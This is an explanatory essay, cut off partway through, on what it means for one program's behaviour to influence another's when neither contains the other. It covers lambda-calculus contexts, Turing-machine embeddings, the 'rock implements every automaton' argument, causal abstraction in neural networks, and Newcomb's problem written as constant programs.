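# Influence between programs when neither contains the other

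## What is being asked?

A computer program can work out what another program will do, either by running a copy of it or by reading its code and proving something about the result without running it. Suppose one program makes a decision, and a second program, the predictor, is meant to print in advance what that decision will be. Most people would say that the prediction depends on the decision. It is hard to say what this dependence is, because each program does only what its code makes it do, and the decision-maker's code may appear nowhere in the predictor's.

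Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory on the forum LessWrong, stated the general problem in a 2025 comment on Roman Malov's post *Why learning about determinism leads to confusion about free will?* He wrote that there is "still no satisfactory account" of how one program's behaviour influences another's when neither has to occur inside the other "at the level of syntax", meaning in the code as written. Asked what he meant by programs, he answered, "Just Turing machines / lambda terms, or something like that." He deliberately left "behaviour" open, to mean whatever a sensible account needs it to mean. This is one person's judgement in a forum thread, and Nesov did not argue that such an account is impossible.

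He offered two descriptions of such a pair. We could say that the first program controls the second, especially if the first understands what is going on, or that the second analyses the first, in the sense of reasoning about it.

For example, a chess program playing White may leave a black pawn alone because it calculates that the program playing Black would recapture. White's program calculates this with its own move generator and scoring, and contains none of Black's code. The recapture never happens on the board, but the pawn survives because Black's program would have made it. So White's program has analysed Black's. If Black's program defends its pawns in order to prevent their capture, it also seems fair to say that it controls White's move. Influence is broader than control, since a program that defended pawns by accident would influence White's move just as much. Control also requires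 the program to choose its behaviour for this effect.

The two descriptions suggest different answers about who is in control. According to one comment in the discussion of *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, you remain in control even if somebody shows you a proof of what you will do, because you determine how proofs about you come out and the people writing them do not. The exception is a person who defers to such proofs, because the proof is then the reason for their behaviour.

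A comment under Malov's post describes a related way for control to fail, known in decision theory as the ASP ("agent simulates predictor") problem. The agent can work out the predictor's output before it acts. If it does so and bases its decision on the result, the predictor's behaviour comes first in the order of reasoning and the agent's follows from it, so the predictor no longer depends on the agent. To keep its influence, the agent has to leave that knowledge unused. If this is right, comparing the programs' size or intelligence won't reveal the direction of influence, because a simple program can control a far more powerful one, provided that the powerful one reasons about it in the right order.

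### Programs as written and programs as run

A Turing machine is a model of a computer with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of states. A table lists, for each state and each symbol under the head, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. This flat list of rows is the whole program. Nothing in the definition marks off a group of rows as a smaller machine inside the larger one, even if a programmer thinks of that group as a subroutine. Nesov mentions this as a reason why "find the part that is the agent" cannot be the general answer.

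The lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church invented before Turing's machines, is just as powerful and looks quite different. Ben Lynn, in *Lambda Calculus*, describes its expressions, called terms, as trees with three kinds of node:

- a variable, such as `x`;
- an application `M N`, which applies the term `M` to the term `N`;
- an abstraction `λx.M`, which is a function that takes an argument `x` and returns `M`.

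Computation consists of one move, called reduction: where a function meets an argument, put the argument in place of the variable. Even truth values are functions. Let `T`, for true, be `λx y.x`, which takes two arguments and returns the first, and let `F`, for false, be `λx y.y`, which returns the second. Negation is then `λp.p F T`, and "not true" reduces like this:

`(λp.p F T) T` → `T F T` → `(λy.F) T` → `F`

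The first step replaces `p` with `T`. The second step applies `T` to `F`, which gives a function that ignores its argument. The third step applies that function to the last `T`, leaving `F`. No further step is possible, so `F` is the term's normal form, or final result.

Lambda terms are trees, and a subterm is any term that is a branch of a larger one. For example, `T` and `λp.p F T` are both subterms of `(λp.p F T) T`. Whether one lambda term occurs inside another therefore has a definite answer, which anyone can find by searching the larger term's tree.

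Programs that differ as written can give the same result when they run, as `(λp.p F T) T` and `F` do. Lynn shows that no lambda term can turn every term into a description of that term's code. The term `(λy.y) x` reduces to `x`, so the calculus treats the two as equal, and anything that uses one could use the other with the same outcome. But a description that spells out the nodes of the first term differs from a description of the second, so a lambda term that produced such descriptions would have to give different results for equal inputs. A program that receives another program as an argument can therefore apply it and use the result, but it cannot read the code. To analyse the code, it needs a description that somebody has supplied.

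Two classical theorems limit what one program can find out about another. The first is that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the run ever ends. (Some runs don't end. For example, `(λx.x x)(λx.x x)` reduces to itself forever.) The second, Rice's theorem, extends this result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, so no program can decide such a property correctly for all programs.

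These theorems rule out a universal predictor, but they have limited bearing on Nesov's question. He is asking what influence is, not for a method that detects it in every case. A relation can be well defined even if no procedure always decides whether it holds, as is true of halting.

Nesov also asks for an account that works in general, "without constructing these programs in particular ways". The reason for the restriction is that dependence is easy to build. Lynn sets out a scheme, due to Mogensen, which encodes any term `M` as a description `⌈M⌉`, and an interpreter `E` such that `E ⌈M⌉` reduces to the normal form of `M` whenever there is one. The description of `T` is

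`λa b c.c(λx.λa b c.c(λy.λa b c.a x))`

and when `E` receives it, the result is `T`. One can search the whole of `E ⌈T⌉` as written and not find `T` in it as a subterm. Even so, nobody would be puzzled about how the result depends on `T`. The interpreter has a slot for a description, and whichever description goes into the slot, the behaviour of the described term comes out. Somebody designed it that way. A predictor in the wild need not have any such slot. It might hold the agent's code in another language, or a rough model of the agent, or a theorem about all agents of a certain kind, with nothing in its code to mark which piece stands for the agent.

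### Nothing to vary

In the ordinary case, the output of a function *f* depends on its input if changing the input can change the output, that is, if there are two inputs, *x* and *x′*, for which *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x′*) differ.

A constant program takes no input, so its code alone determines its output. Nesov's earlier post *Controlling Constant Programs* used such programs to model Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to act when your action has been predicted. Two constant programs have only one output each, so the definition above can't be applied to them.

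A program called Counter finds the thousandth prime number, 7919, by trial division and prints its last digit, 9. A second program, Reader, has a description of Counter, proves what Counter will print, and prints that digit. A third program, Parrot, consists of a single instruction to print 9. It seems that Reader's output follows Counter's, while Parrot's only happens to match it. The natural way to express this difference is that if Counter had printed 7, Reader would also have printed 7, but Parrot would still have printed 9.

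There are two ways to suppose that Counter prints 7, and both have problems. The first is to edit Counter's code. That makes it a different program, and Reader, which still holds the description of the old one, goes on printing 9, so by this test Reader does not depend on Counter at all. One could edit the description inside Reader to match, but that requires deciding beforehand which piece of Reader stands for Counter, which is what a general account was supposed to provide. The second way is to leave the code alone and suppose that this very program prints 7. Then the last digit of 7919 is 7, which contradicts arithmetic, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. "If Counter printed 7, Reader would print 7" comes out true, and so does "if Counter printed 7, Reader would print 4".

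Looking for a function that maps one output to the other doesn't help either, because several functions fit the printed outputs equally well. Counter and Reader both print 9, which is consistent with *f*(*x*) = *x*, *f*(*x*) = 9 and *f*(*x*) = 18 − *x*. Under the first function, Reader would always predict Counter's output correctly. Under the second, Reader's output would not depend on Counter's, and under the third, it would fall as Counter's rose.

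A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a program gave an output that it provably does not give. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists such claims among the major open problems of decision theory. In its version, an agent must reason about what would happen if it took one action, although it can prove that it will take another.

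### Choosing inside the world

The question is more troubling when it concerns people, as it did in Malov's post, than when it concerns digits of primes. Malov suggested that determinism seems to threaten free will because of how we understand simple systems. Someone who can hold a whole system in their head, from its starting conditions to its end result, comes to see it as a giant look-up table that already contains the answer, and then extends that feeling to themselves. Malov argued that no such table exists for a human being, that somebody or something still has to carry out the computation, and that this process is the person, wherever it happens.

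Nesov answered that some confusion is still appropriate, because even if a person is a computation, it remains unclear in what sense its result makes a difference to anything else when that result was never going to be otherwise. He described the missing relation between programs as a building block of "acausal consequentialism", by which he meant choosing for the sake of consequences that the choice need not physically cause. This would be one way to make sense of free will in a deterministic world. But another participant in the thread thought that most people take free will to mean the ability to have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances, and no theory of dependence between deterministic programs will supply that.

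Demski and Garrabrant approach the same difficulty from engineering and explain it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses buttons, and the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold the entire game in his mind and never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Choosing is straightforward for Alexei. He considers each possible input, works out what it leads to, and picks the best. In symbols, he finds the action *a* that maximises *f*(*a*).

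The best-known formal model of such a player is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Each environment is defined as a program that takes the agent's actions as input. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it cannot be one of the environments it considers.

Emmy is playing real life, so her environment contains her and has no separate input for her choices. Her action is itself a fact about the environment, and she only ever takes one, so it is unclear what it means for her to choose an action that is better than the rest. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like her embedded and list four characteristics: they have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind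 of parts as everything around them.

For Nesov's question, the lack of channels matters most. Without them, there is no *f* to maximise until someone specifies how the world depends on what Emmy does. Demski and Garrabrant give a reason to doubt the obvious proposal, which is to find Emmy in the world and trace what follows from that spot, because a large enough environment may contain other copies of her. They write that if two robots run the same source code and have had the same experiences, whether the first should act as though its decision controlled both depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". Nesov's cases also include people and programs that only reason about what Emmy might do.

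Little has been written about this question under its own name. Most of the relevant work comes from decision theory, where the puzzles about prediction arose, and from logic and the theory of programs. Theories of embedded agents need an answer and have mostly had to assume one. Software engineers talk about dependence every day, but *Demystifying Dependence*, which Daniel Jackson of MIT co-wrote, observes that the term had escaped precise definition. The paper offers a definition based on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation. Applying it requires specifying which changes to a program count as "reasonable". An engineer can usually say which changes those are, but they are in dispute for Counter and Reader.

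## When is one program inside another, and when does the part affect the whole?

According to the containment account of influence, an agent affects the world through the places where it occurs in it. To learn what Emmy's choice does, you would find Emmy in her environment, replace her with something else, and see what changed. This works even if the program containing the part is constant, because the place the part occupies can be treated as an input and varied.

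### Replacing the part

The lambda calculus turns this idea into an exact definition. A context is a lambda term with one hole in it. Its usual symbol is `C[ ]`, and `C[M]` is the term that results from putting `M` into the hole. `M` affects `C[M]` if there is another term `N` for which `C[N]` gives a different result. (Results differ if the normal forms differ, or if one term has a normal form and the other reduces forever.)

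For example, in `(λp.p F T) [ ]` the hole is where negation expects its argument. With `T` in the hole the whole reduces to `F`, and with `F` in the hole it reduces to `T`. So `T` affects `(λp.p F T) T`, even though that term is a constant program that always reduces to `F`.

Since terms that reduce to the same result are interchangeable, a part can affect the whole only through its behaviour. The containment account therefore at least answers the kind of question Nesov asked.

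Programmers use contexts all the time. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, O'Connor (2026) models a language-model agent as a program that pauses whenever it calls the model. The paused program is a context, and the model's reply fills the hole. The call is written in the program, so nobody has to search for the hole.

But a part can also occur in the whole without affecting it. Let `K` be `λx.λy.x`. This is the same term as `T`, under the name it usually has when its job is to throw away its second argument. Whatever `a` and `M` are,

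`K a M` → `(λy.a) M` → `a`

A search of `K a M` will find `M`, but replacing `M` never changes the result. The containment account must therefore count only the parts whose replacement changes the result.

Even this can depend on the order of evaluation. Suppose `M` is the term `(λx.x x)(λx.x x)`, whose evaluation never ends. An evaluator that starts with the outermost function discards `M` and returns `a`, so `M` has no effect. Most programming languages evaluate each argument before passing it on. An evaluator of that kind never finishes evaluating `M`, so `M` keeps the whole program from finishing.

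Replacing one part at a time, using a context with one hole, can also miss an influence. Let `or` be `λp q.p T q`, which returns true if either argument is true. In `or T T`, replacing either argument with `F` leaves the result unchanged, but replacing both changes it to `F`. You can detect this effect by allowing contexts with several holes, but then you have to say which parts to replace together.

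A similar test exists for ordinary programs with variables. Cousot (2019), in *Abstract Semantic Dependency*, defined what it means for a variable `y`, observed at a certain point in a program, to depend on the initial value of a variable `x`. You compare two runs that start with the same values for everything except `x`. If the successive values of `y` at that point differ somewhere between the runs, then `y` depends on `x` there. Take this program:

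`y = 1; if (x == 0) { y = x; }`

The final value of `y` depends on `x`, since it is 0 if `x` started at 0 and 1 otherwise. Just after the assignment inside the braces, `y` does not depend on `x`, even though the assignment is `y = x`. The program only gets there when `x` is 0, so `y` is 0 at that point in every run.

Another of Cousot's examples closely resembles `K a M`. After `y = x; y = y - x;`, `y` is 0 whatever `x` was, so comparing whole runs shows that `y` does not depend on `x`. An analysis that follows the text step by step will still report a dependency, because the first instruction makes `y` depend on `x` and the second makes the new `y` depend on both `x` and the old `y`.

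Cousot also had to decide what counts as an observation. The loop `while (x > 0) x = x - 1;` never touches `y`, but the number of times you could look at `y` inside the loop depends on `x`. This can matter in security, since an attacker might learn `x` by timing the loop. Cousot left such cases out, calling this an arbitrary choice that follows the tradition of compiler writers. He also left out programs that reach the observation point in one run and never reach it in the other, saying "Absence of observation is not an observation" in a talk on the same work, *Calculational design of a static dependency analysis* (2019).

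So even where there are starting values to vary, what counts as a dependency depends on what we choose to look at. By Rice's theorem, no program can compute the exact relation, and practical tools report either too many dependencies or too few. This doesn't trouble engineers much, because they know which variables they care about. The bigger problem for Nesov's question is that the definition compares two runs of one program from different starting values, and Counter has only one run. Contexts avoid this problem by treating the part's place as a variable, which works as long as there is such a place.

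### Every term contains every other

What we care about in a program is usually what it does, not how somebody wrote it. It is therefore tempting to say that `W` contains `M` if `W` behaves like some term that has `M` as a subterm. This makes containment trivial, because for any terms `W` and `M`,

`K W M` → `(λy.W) M` → `W`

`W` behaves exactly like `K W M`, which has `M` in it, so every term contains every other. A term for the number two would contain a chess program, and also Emmy if Emmy is a lambda term.

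In `K W M`, the part `K` makes a difference to the whole, although `M` does not. Replacing `K` with `F` makes the term reduce to `M` instead of `W`. So every `W` behaves like a term in which `K` occurs and matters. Other parts can also be made to matter. Corrado Böhm proved in 1968 that, unless two normal forms are just different ways of writing the same function, some context reduces to `T` with the first in its hole and to `F` with the second. Applying the result to `W` and `V` gives a term that reduces to `W` with the first normal form in the hole and to `V` with the second. Almost any part can therefore be made to matter to almost any whole without changing what the whole does.

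The containment account seems to have to be about code as written, because two terms can be equal in the calculus even though only one of them contains the agent.

 

### Machines with no marked parts

A Turing machine has a table rather than branches, so we can look for the agent's table inside the world's. We can draw each machine as a diagram, with a circle for every state and an arrow for every row of the table. We label each arrow with the symbol the head reads, the symbol it writes and the move it makes. Let A be the agent's machine, and let B be a machine that computes a model of the world. A could be tiny, for example a machine that copies the first cell of its tape into the second, goes back and halts. We want a relation between the two diagrams that holds when A runs inside B.

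Such a relation should allow for what can happen to an agent in its world. An anvil might fall on the agent's head, so B must be able to stop running A for good. The rest of the world doesn't pause while the agent thinks, so B must be able to do other things between A's steps. B must also be able to interrupt A halfway through a computation, since something might do that to the agent. Ideally, the relation would be efficient to check and would depend on what A computes rather than how A is written.

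Researchers in formal methods, who prove that hardware and software do what they should, compare systems by a relation called simulation. It gives a first definition. A simulation embedding pairs states of A with states of B so that:

- every starting state of A has a partner in B;
- if `p` has the partner `q`, and A has an arrow from `p` to `p′`, then B has an arrow with the same label from `q` to some partner of `p′`.

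A has an arrow for every symbol it might read, so these conditions determine every arrow that leaves `q`. B's diagram therefore contains a replica of A, which B runs like a subroutine, without interruption. This requirement is too rigid for an agent in a changing world. A weak simulation embedding relaxes the second condition by requiring only a path in B where A has a single arrow. B can then do other things along the way, such as moving to the part of the tape where it keeps A's memory, and it can leave the path and never return.

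Both definitions still require an embedding of A as written. An embedding up to equivalence instead consists of a machine A′ that computes the same function as A, together with a weak simulation embedding of A′ in B.

| | Agent can stop for good | World runs alongside | Agent can be cut off | Efficient to check | Independent of how A is written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation embedding | yes | no | no | yes | no |
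| Weak simulation embedding | yes | yes | yes | probably | no |
| Embedding up to equivalence | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The last definition is uncomputable because no algorithm can decide whether two machines compute the same function, even if both always halt. Given any program P, we can build a machine that receives a number *n*, runs P for *n* steps, and outputs 1 if P has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. This machine always halts, and it outputs 0 for every *n* exactly when P never halts. An algorithm that could decide whether it computes the same function as a machine that always outputs 0 would therefore solve the halting problem.

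The computable definitions have problems too. Neither requires B to ever reach the states paired with A's, so B's table could hold a perfect replica of the agent that never runs. Adding the requirement would make the relation undecidable, because deciding whether a machine ever enters a given state is as hard as the halting problem. The strict definition also misses agents that B stores as data. A universal Turing machine can run any program described on its tape, but its fixed table has room for replicas of only a few machines. Under the strict definition, then, a universal machine running Emmy usually doesn't contain her.

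Equivalence causes a different problem for constant programs. Counter takes no input, so every program that prints 9 is equivalent to it, including Parrot. If embedding is defined up to equivalence, Counter is therefore embedded wherever Parrot runs. This is the same collapse as with `K W M`, and the definition no longer distinguishes Reader from Parrot.

A definition of embedding can also be too strict, ruling out embeddings between machines that nobody could tell apart from outside. O'Connor gives a small example using machines that have a set of states, a prompt sent to a language model in each state, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the model's reply. An embedding maps the states of one machine one-to-one to states of another, so that the prompts match and the steps correspond. O'Connor proves that a language model can never distinguish a machine from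 its embedded copy.

The converse is false. For example, two machines might each have three states and never leave the state they start in, whatever the model replies. In the first machine, two states show the prompt "red" and one shows "blue". In the second, one shows "red" and two show "blue". For every state of either machine, the other has a state that shows the same prompt forever, so the model can't distinguish the machines. But an embedding of the first machine in the second would have to send its two red states to two different red states, and the second has only one. The second doesn't embed in the first either, because it has two blue states and the first has only one.

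The example depends entirely on the one-to-one requirement. O'Connor remarks that his proof doesn't use the requirement, and without it each of these machines maps into the other. The machines' behaviour doesn't determine whether duplicate states count, so someone still has to decide.

### Matching runs instead of code

The 2016 blog post *When Does One Program Embed Another?* takes another approach, comparing what the machines do step by step and ignoring their tables. It sets aside the standard way of relating problems in complexity theory, where one problem reduces to another if you could solve the first quickly given instant answers to the second. It does so because reductions only concern inputs and outputs, and a program with neither might still simulate another program inside it.

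The post starts by representing the complete history of a run as a grid of bits, with time along one side and the cells of the tape along the other. It first proposes that B embeds A if some computable function maps each square in A's history to a square in B's history that holds the same bit.

This condition is far too easy to meet. B's history needs only one square with a 0 and one square with a 1. The function can run A, find the bit at each square, and point to whichever of B's two squares matches. The function then does all the computing, and B could be almost anything. The blogger considers limiting how much computation the function may do, but doubts this would help and turns to causality instead.

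The second proposal adds interventions, following Judea Pearl's theory of causation. If you flip a bit during a run, the rest of the run proceeds from there in a definite way. So we require that when you flip a bit in A and the corresponding bit in B, all the other bits still correspond afterwards. This rules out the trick with two squares, because flipping one of A's zeros changes whatever A computes from that zero, while flipping B's single zero changes the bit corresponding to every zero in A.

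Interventions are attractive for constant programs in particular, because they offer another way to suppose that Counter prints 7. You leave its code alone and change one bit during the run. This causes no contradiction, because the altered run breaks the machine's rules at one step. If B is running a copy of Counter, you make the corresponding change in B and see what B prints. This gives a good answer for worlds that carry out the agent's computation. But it needs a corresponding place in B, and a program that only proves what Counter will print may not have one.

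The post lets each bit of A correspond to a pattern in B, meaning a list of squares together with a rule that classifies their contents as 1, 0 or invalid. Matching each bit of A to a single bit of B would also be too narrow, because B might simulate physics in enough detail to contain a computer made of transistors that runs A. A bit of A would then correspond to an electric charge in the simulated computer, and recognising that charge may take thousands of B's bits. Flipping A's bit in B means changing the squares so that their classification switches between 1 and 0, and every way of doing this should work.

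The blogger found this version the most satisfying, but gave two counterexamples. The first is a program that computes every Boolean expression, from simplest to most complicated, and stores the values of the smaller expressions to use in the larger ones. Each step of any computation is a Boolean function of earlier bits, so this program embeds every other program, with the right causal connections. That seems wrong, much as it would be wrong to call the digits of pi a computer because they probably contain every finite string of bits.

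In the second counterexample, B runs a faithful copy of A but also checks for tampering. It tests for some property that A's real history always has, such as a rough balance of zeros and ones, and stops if the property fails. Intuitively B is running A, but the definition rejects it because B responds to interventions by stopping. The first counterexample shows the opposite error, since there the definition accepts a program that seems to simulate nothing in particular.

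If A writes a bit and reads it again a hundred steps later, matching bits to patterns requires a separate pattern in B for each step in between, even though the bit doesn't change. Another version in the post tries to fix this by matching patterns to patterns, so that a whole stretch of A's history can correspond to a single pattern in B. The matching has to cover all of A's history, both in the real run and under every intervention, and B has to keep in step with A throughout.

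But B can now satisfy the definition even if it is a physics simulation with no computer in it. We can match A's entire history with B's entire history, and match each intervention on A with an altered version of B's history that includes a computer running A with that intervention. Every change to A then has a corresponding change to B that agrees with it. As before, the matching supplies the computer that B lacks. The post ends with a note that more work is needed.

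### Whether a rock runs every program

Philosophers met this problem earlier, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. As Shagrir reports, Hilary Putnam proved in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. John Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor. Both were attacking the idea that having a mind means carrying out the right computation, because if they were right, a rock would have the same functional organisation as a person.

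Putnam's argument works by relabelling. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, on and off, for six seconds. A rock exposed to heat and light is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so it passes through six different states in that time. If we call its states at seconds one, three and five "on" and the other three "off", the rock goes through the automaton's states in the right order. This is bit-to-bit matching without interventions, which succeeds because whoever chooses the labels has already worked out what the automaton does.

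*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) argues that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation, the relation between a computation and the physical system that carries it out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes Chalmers's proposal. The automaton's states should be lists of separate values, and the physical system must divide into corresponding parts whose causal relations to one another mirror the rules by which the values change. To implement the automaton, a rock must therefore do more than go through the right sequence once; if one of its parts had been different, the others would have to have changed as the rules require.

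This is the same remedy as adding interventions, and it has a difficulty with constant programs. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a finite stretch of time, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a particular program. This leaves out nearly everything of interest about a word processor, which has to respond to whatever you type. But Counter takes no input and only ever goes through one sequence of states. If only what actually happens can count, then a rock runs Counter. To deny this, we need facts about what Counter and the rock would have done in other circumstances, and for Counter those facts are what we were trying to explain.

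*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), a more recent attempt to block Putnam's argument, clearly has this limitation. It argues that relabelling cannot produce independent outputs. If a system's state at one moment determines its state at the next, the later state adds almost no information to the earlier one, and a wall gives no independent outputs in response to different inputs. This argument excludes the wall, but it can't help to identify a copy of Counter, because a constant program has no different inputs to respond to.

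### The same problem in neural networks

Geiger and colleagues develop Chalmers's idea with the theory of causal abstraction, which researchers use to find out what algorithm a neural network has learned. They start with a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. One of their example models has four inputs, A1 to A4. The variable B1 records whether A1 and A2 are equal, B2 records whether A3 and A4 are equal, and the output C records whether B1 and B2 agree. An intervention overrides one of the rules, for instance by fixing B2 at 1 whatever the inputs are.

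A high-level model *H* is an abstraction of a low-level system *L* if there is a map τ from the states of *L* to the states of *H*, and a map ω from interventions on *L* to interventions on *H*, such that

τ(Run(*L* under *i*)) = Run(*H* under ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that the map covers. In words, it makes no difference whether you intervene on the low-level system, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the high-level model.

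In the simplest case, each high-level variable corresponds to its own group of low-level ones. Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which one unit computes A1 − A2 and another A2 − A1, with negative results set to zero. The two units are equal exactly when A1 and A2 are, so together they correspond to B1. Trained networks rarely divide into such clear groups. Earlier work by Geiger and others found no such grouping in a network trained on this task, but found the algorithm after rotating the space of the units' values. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a reversible recoding of *L* before the grouping, and say that *L* implements *H* if *H* is an abstraction of some permitted recoding of *L*.

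The answer then depends on which recodings we permit. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that computes whether A1 equals A2, and separately computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No wire in this circuit carries B2, the comparison of A3 with A4, but you can recover B2 by comparing the two values the circuit computes, and this recoding is reversible. To intervene on B1 in the recoded circuit, you have to replace two of the original rules together. They ask whether we would want to say that such a circuit implements the first one, and they don't settle which recodings to permit.

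In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the answer is trivial if there is no limit on the recodings, because under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every neural network that solves it. Two of the assumptions are that each layer of the network preserves all the information about the input, and that for every possible answer, some setting of each layer produces it. A sufficiently powerful recoding can therefore read the input off the layer, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and choose a setting that makes the network produce that answer. The function from the 2016 post worked the same way, running A itself and pointing to the bits it needed.

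The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that the network is large enough for its units to match the order of the algorithm's steps, and that it solves the task. The proof also covers only interventions that replace a value with one the network would have had on some other input. Sutter and colleagues say that the recoding in their proof is an extreme form of overfitting, and that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the recoding from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

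So they also tried to learn such recodings. Their test runs the network on one input, swaps in part of what it computed on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. On the equality task above, a flexible recoding passed more than 80% of the tests on a small three-layer network even when the network was untrained, with random weights. They repeated this with the Pythia language models, on a task where the model is given a sentence about two people and has to name the one who receives something. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but a flexible recoding aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size.

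Every kind of recoding failed for one algorithm, which copies the first input and computes the answer from there. Accuracy stayed around 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited power of the recodings they used. Trained versions of the smaller Pythia models also aligned less well than untrained ones, although a test of whether a model has learned an algorithm should show the reverse.

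The experiments suggest a possible way out. As the largest model trained, simpler and simpler recodings were enough for a perfect match, and a linear recoding came close only once training was complete. Perhaps a network implements an algorithm to the extent that a simple recoding reveals it, so that the recoding itself can't supply the algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade simplicity against accuracy. Allowing only linear recodings avoids the triviality, but it would miss information that some networks seem to store in non-linear ways.

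Even with the right class of recodings, this test would not work for Counter. It swaps in values from runs on other inputs, and Counter has no other inputs, so every swap leaves the run unchanged. The test can then only compare outputs, and Counter and Parrot both output 9. More drastic interventions, such as flipping an arbitrary bit halfway through the search for primes, would distinguish the two programs. But these require specifying which bits to flip and what they correspond to in the other program, and Parrot, which has a single instruction, has nothing that corresponds to a search for primes.

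## Why is it not enough to find the agent inside the world?

Even with a perfect method for finding one program inside another, the containment account would still have trouble with prediction. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor that is almost never wrong predicted your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both.

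Nozick found that almost everyone thinks the answer is obvious, but that people divide about evenly over what it is. Some favor taking one box because people who do so leave with a million. Others favor taking both because the money is already there or it isn't, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more. Causal decision theory recommends taking both because it judges an act by what it brings about, while evidential decision theory recommends taking one because it judges an act by what you should expect on learning that you have done it. Yudkowsky writes in *Timeless Decision Theory* that the dispute between the two theories has gone on for decades and that many theorists are unhappy with both.

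### Newcomb's problem as a program

Vladimir Slepnev turned the problem into code in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. Slightly tidied, his program looks like this:

```
world():
    opaque = 0    if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The program `agent()` returns 1 to take one box and 2 to take both. The first line is the prediction and the second is the choice. If `agent()` returns 1, the opaque box holds 1,000,000 and `world()` returns 1,000,000. If `agent()` returns 2, the opaque box is empty and `world()` returns 1,000.

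Both programs are constant, so neither takes an input. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov argues against treating the two calls to `agent()` as an input to `world()`, because you can paste the agent's code into both places, and then no single element of the program is left to vary. The containment account can still handle `world()` by treating it as a context with two holes, which gives the right payoffs as long as we fill both holes with the same thing.

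Nesov then changes one line:

```
world2():
    opaque = 0    if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

Here `agent2()` is the predictor. It is a constant program that computes the same output as `agent()`, and we know that it does, but it need not resemble `agent()` in any other way. If you search `world2()` for the agent, you find one hole where there used to be two. These are the payoffs for every combination of outputs:

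| | `agent2()` returns 1 | `agent2()` returns 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `agent()` returns 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| `agent()` returns 2 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

An agent that varies only its own call compares payoffs within one column. If it assumes that the predictor returns 1, it expects 1,000,000 for one box and 1,001,000 for two. If it assumes that the predictor returns 2, two boxes still pay 1,000 more. So it takes both boxes, `agent2()` also returns 2, and it gets 1,000. The payoff of 1,001,000 requires the two programs to return different outputs, which they never do.

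A reader of Nesov's post asked what was wrong with a simple algorithm based on the containment account: put each possible action in place of the agent's call in the world's source code, run the result, and return the action with the best outcome. The reply was just to look at `world2()`. In a similar exchange under Slepnev's post, a commenter pointed out that when all the calls to the agent are easy to find, replacing them with a constant works as well as Slepnev's own method, in which the agent searches for proofs about what each action would lead to. Slepnev admitted that his method did not add much in such cases, except that the agent would detect an `agent2()` that provably returned the same value.

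*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a 2012 forum post, describes how a program could make the mistake. The agent evaluates the world program, allowing each function in it a limited number of steps, and replaces any function that takes too long with an unknown. It has to do this with every copy of itself, since it could never finish simulating a program that was simulating it in turn. The result is a formula for the payoff with several unknowns, one of which is the agent's own output. The agent assumes some probabilities for the others and picks its best output. In `world2()`, where one of the calls has been renamed to `agent2()`, let *p* be the probability that `agent2()` returns 1. One box is then worth 1,000,000*p* and two boxes are worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so the agent takes two boxes whatever *p* is. In the original `world()`, both calls are to the same function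 and so become the same unknown, and even this agent takes one box.

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives the same diagnosis of causal decision theory. The calculation cuts the act off from the source code that produced it, although the predictor based its decision on that code. The agent therefore expects to find the million at the base rate, whatever it does.

Nesov adds that he could have put a third program, `agent3()`, in the second line of `world2()`. Then the code the agent knows as its own would not appear anywhere in the world, and the containment account would imply that the agent's decision makes no difference, even to which boxes it takes.

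The agent's code can also occur where its behaviour is irrelevant. One sceptic about these constant worlds imagined a program that pays a dollar if the agent's source code, read as a number, is prime. Such a world has to contain the agent's code to test it, but the payment is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent has nothing to control.

### Dependence that somebody has written down

You might think that the trouble comes from leaving out the input, and that whoever poses the problem should say what depends on the agent. Nesov's third program does this:

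```
world3(action):
    opaque = 0    if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if action == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

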